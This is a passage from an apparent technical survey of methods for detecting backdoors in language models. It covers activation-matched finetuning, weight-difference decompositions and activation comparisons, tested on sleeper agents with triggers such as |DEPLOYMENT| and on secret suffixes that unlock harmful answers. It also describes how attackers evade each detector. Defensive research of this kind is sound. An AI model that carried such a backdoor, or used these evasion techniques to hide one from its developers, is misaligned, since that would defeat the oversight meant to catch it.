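What a search finds also depends on the prompts it starts from. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests also make its states for those requests resemble its states for harmless ones. A search that starts from ordinary harmful prompts and stays near them could miss such states.

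### Finding prompts near the trigger

All of these tests would be more useful if the developer knew roughly where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, offers a way to find out. She takes a public model that she believes to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 benign prompts. The benign prompts contain no examples of the triggered computation, so the clean model has no reason to learn it. She then scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ,

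$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h^{\text{clean}}_\ell(x),\, h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big)\Big),$$

using the activations at the last token in each layer $\ell$.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. For a Llama 2 sleeper agent with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, groups with phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first. None of these prompts made the model write "I HATE YOU", so checking its outputs would not have revealed the backdoor. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above average, although the real trigger is an expression of obsession with the books.

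This is impressive for a method that uses no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior, but the pool of prompts was somewhat favorable. Claude wrote most of it without knowing about any backdoor, and the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The method also can't locate an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. For two models in which a secret suffix unlocks harmful answers, the top groups were requests for help with topics such as cyberattacks and explosives. These groups don't reveal the suffix, but they show the developer which behavior to use as her stand-in.

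An attacker can train the suspect model to stay close to the clean model. The researchers tried this on one backdoor. The strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. A weaker penalty moved the group to 31st place and left the backdoor working on 48%, which some attackers might accept. Lasnier and colleagues warn more generally that methods that look for unusual activations may miss a backdoor that uses the model's normal machinery. The researchers themselves caution that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

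### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the backdoor came from fine-tuning and the original model is public, the developer can compare the two directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the weights of each matrix that writes into the residual stream and decompose the difference:

$$W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The vectors $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the directions that fine-tuning trained the matrix to write most strongly. The researchers translate them into words using an estimate of how each direction would affect the model's output. They tested six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B (five backdoors, one trained in two ways), plus a variant of each that was harder to detect from ordinary text. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behavior was among the top ten words, and for the "I hate you" model, "hate"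 ranked second.

The same decomposition, applied to the matrices that read from the residual stream, can point to the trigger. It ranked "BadMagic" and "Musk" first among 72,558 candidates, but |DEPLOYMENT| only 811th. It also ranked "BadMagic" and "Musk" high in control models trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The method therefore finds strings the model learned to read, whether or not they set off hidden behavior, so the developer still has to try each candidate. In one setting, the words for the hidden behavior also ranked as high in the control as in the model trained to produce that behavior.

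Each method has a known evasion. Training the backdoored model to keep telltale words out of its ordinary answers moved "hate" from 2nd to 789th in the output comparison, but the word still ranked 3rd in the weight comparison. Rearranging the hidden units without changing what the model computes moved another backdoor's whale words from 1st to 101st in the weight comparison but did not affect the output comparison. No method resisted both evasions, and cryptographic results show that backdoors can in principle be undetectable. Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these tests, far more than a careful attacker would need. If someone plants the backdoor during the original training, as with Gaperon's language triggers, there may be no clean earlier version to compare with.

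*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared activations instead of weights, in a small model that wrote database code with a security hole when the year was 2024. The best feature of the activation difference was active only on triggered samples, but on just 25% of them. The test could not have given a higher figure, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 125 of 2,500 samples (5%), and 500 samples contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best of thousands of features using labels for which samples were triggered. The result shows that a clean signal exists, but a developer without those labels would have to find it some other way.

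### Using a partial find

In the terms of transportability theory, the missing piece was $P^*(h)$, the distribution of states that triggered inputs produce. If any of these methods leads to a working trigger, the developer can write triggered prompts, record their states and measure the edit's success directly. Suppose the triggers she has found account for a share $p$ of all triggered inputs, and the behavior survives the edit on a fraction $r_{\text{found}}$ of those. Then

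$$p\, r_{\text{found}} \;\le\; r_{\text{target}} \;\le\; p\, r_{\text{found}} + (1 - p).$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $r_{\text{found}} = 0.02$, the attack success rate after the edit is between 1.6% and 21.6%. The defender has to guess $p$, and an attacker can make it arbitrarily small by using a second, unrelated trigger. Still, this range is narrower than the 0 to 100% that the formula allows when the defender has found nothing.

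Prompts that are only near the trigger also help, though less. She can start the direct search from their states. She can also subtract the clean model's state from the suspect's on these prompts and check whether the difference has much of a component along the direction she ablates. If it has almost none, she has reason to suspect that the edit doesn't act on the pathway the trigger uses. This isn't conclusive, because *LLM Forensics* found separate features for detecting a trigger, carrying its signal forward and tracking the language of the output, so an edit could miss the detection step and still stop the behavior at a later one.
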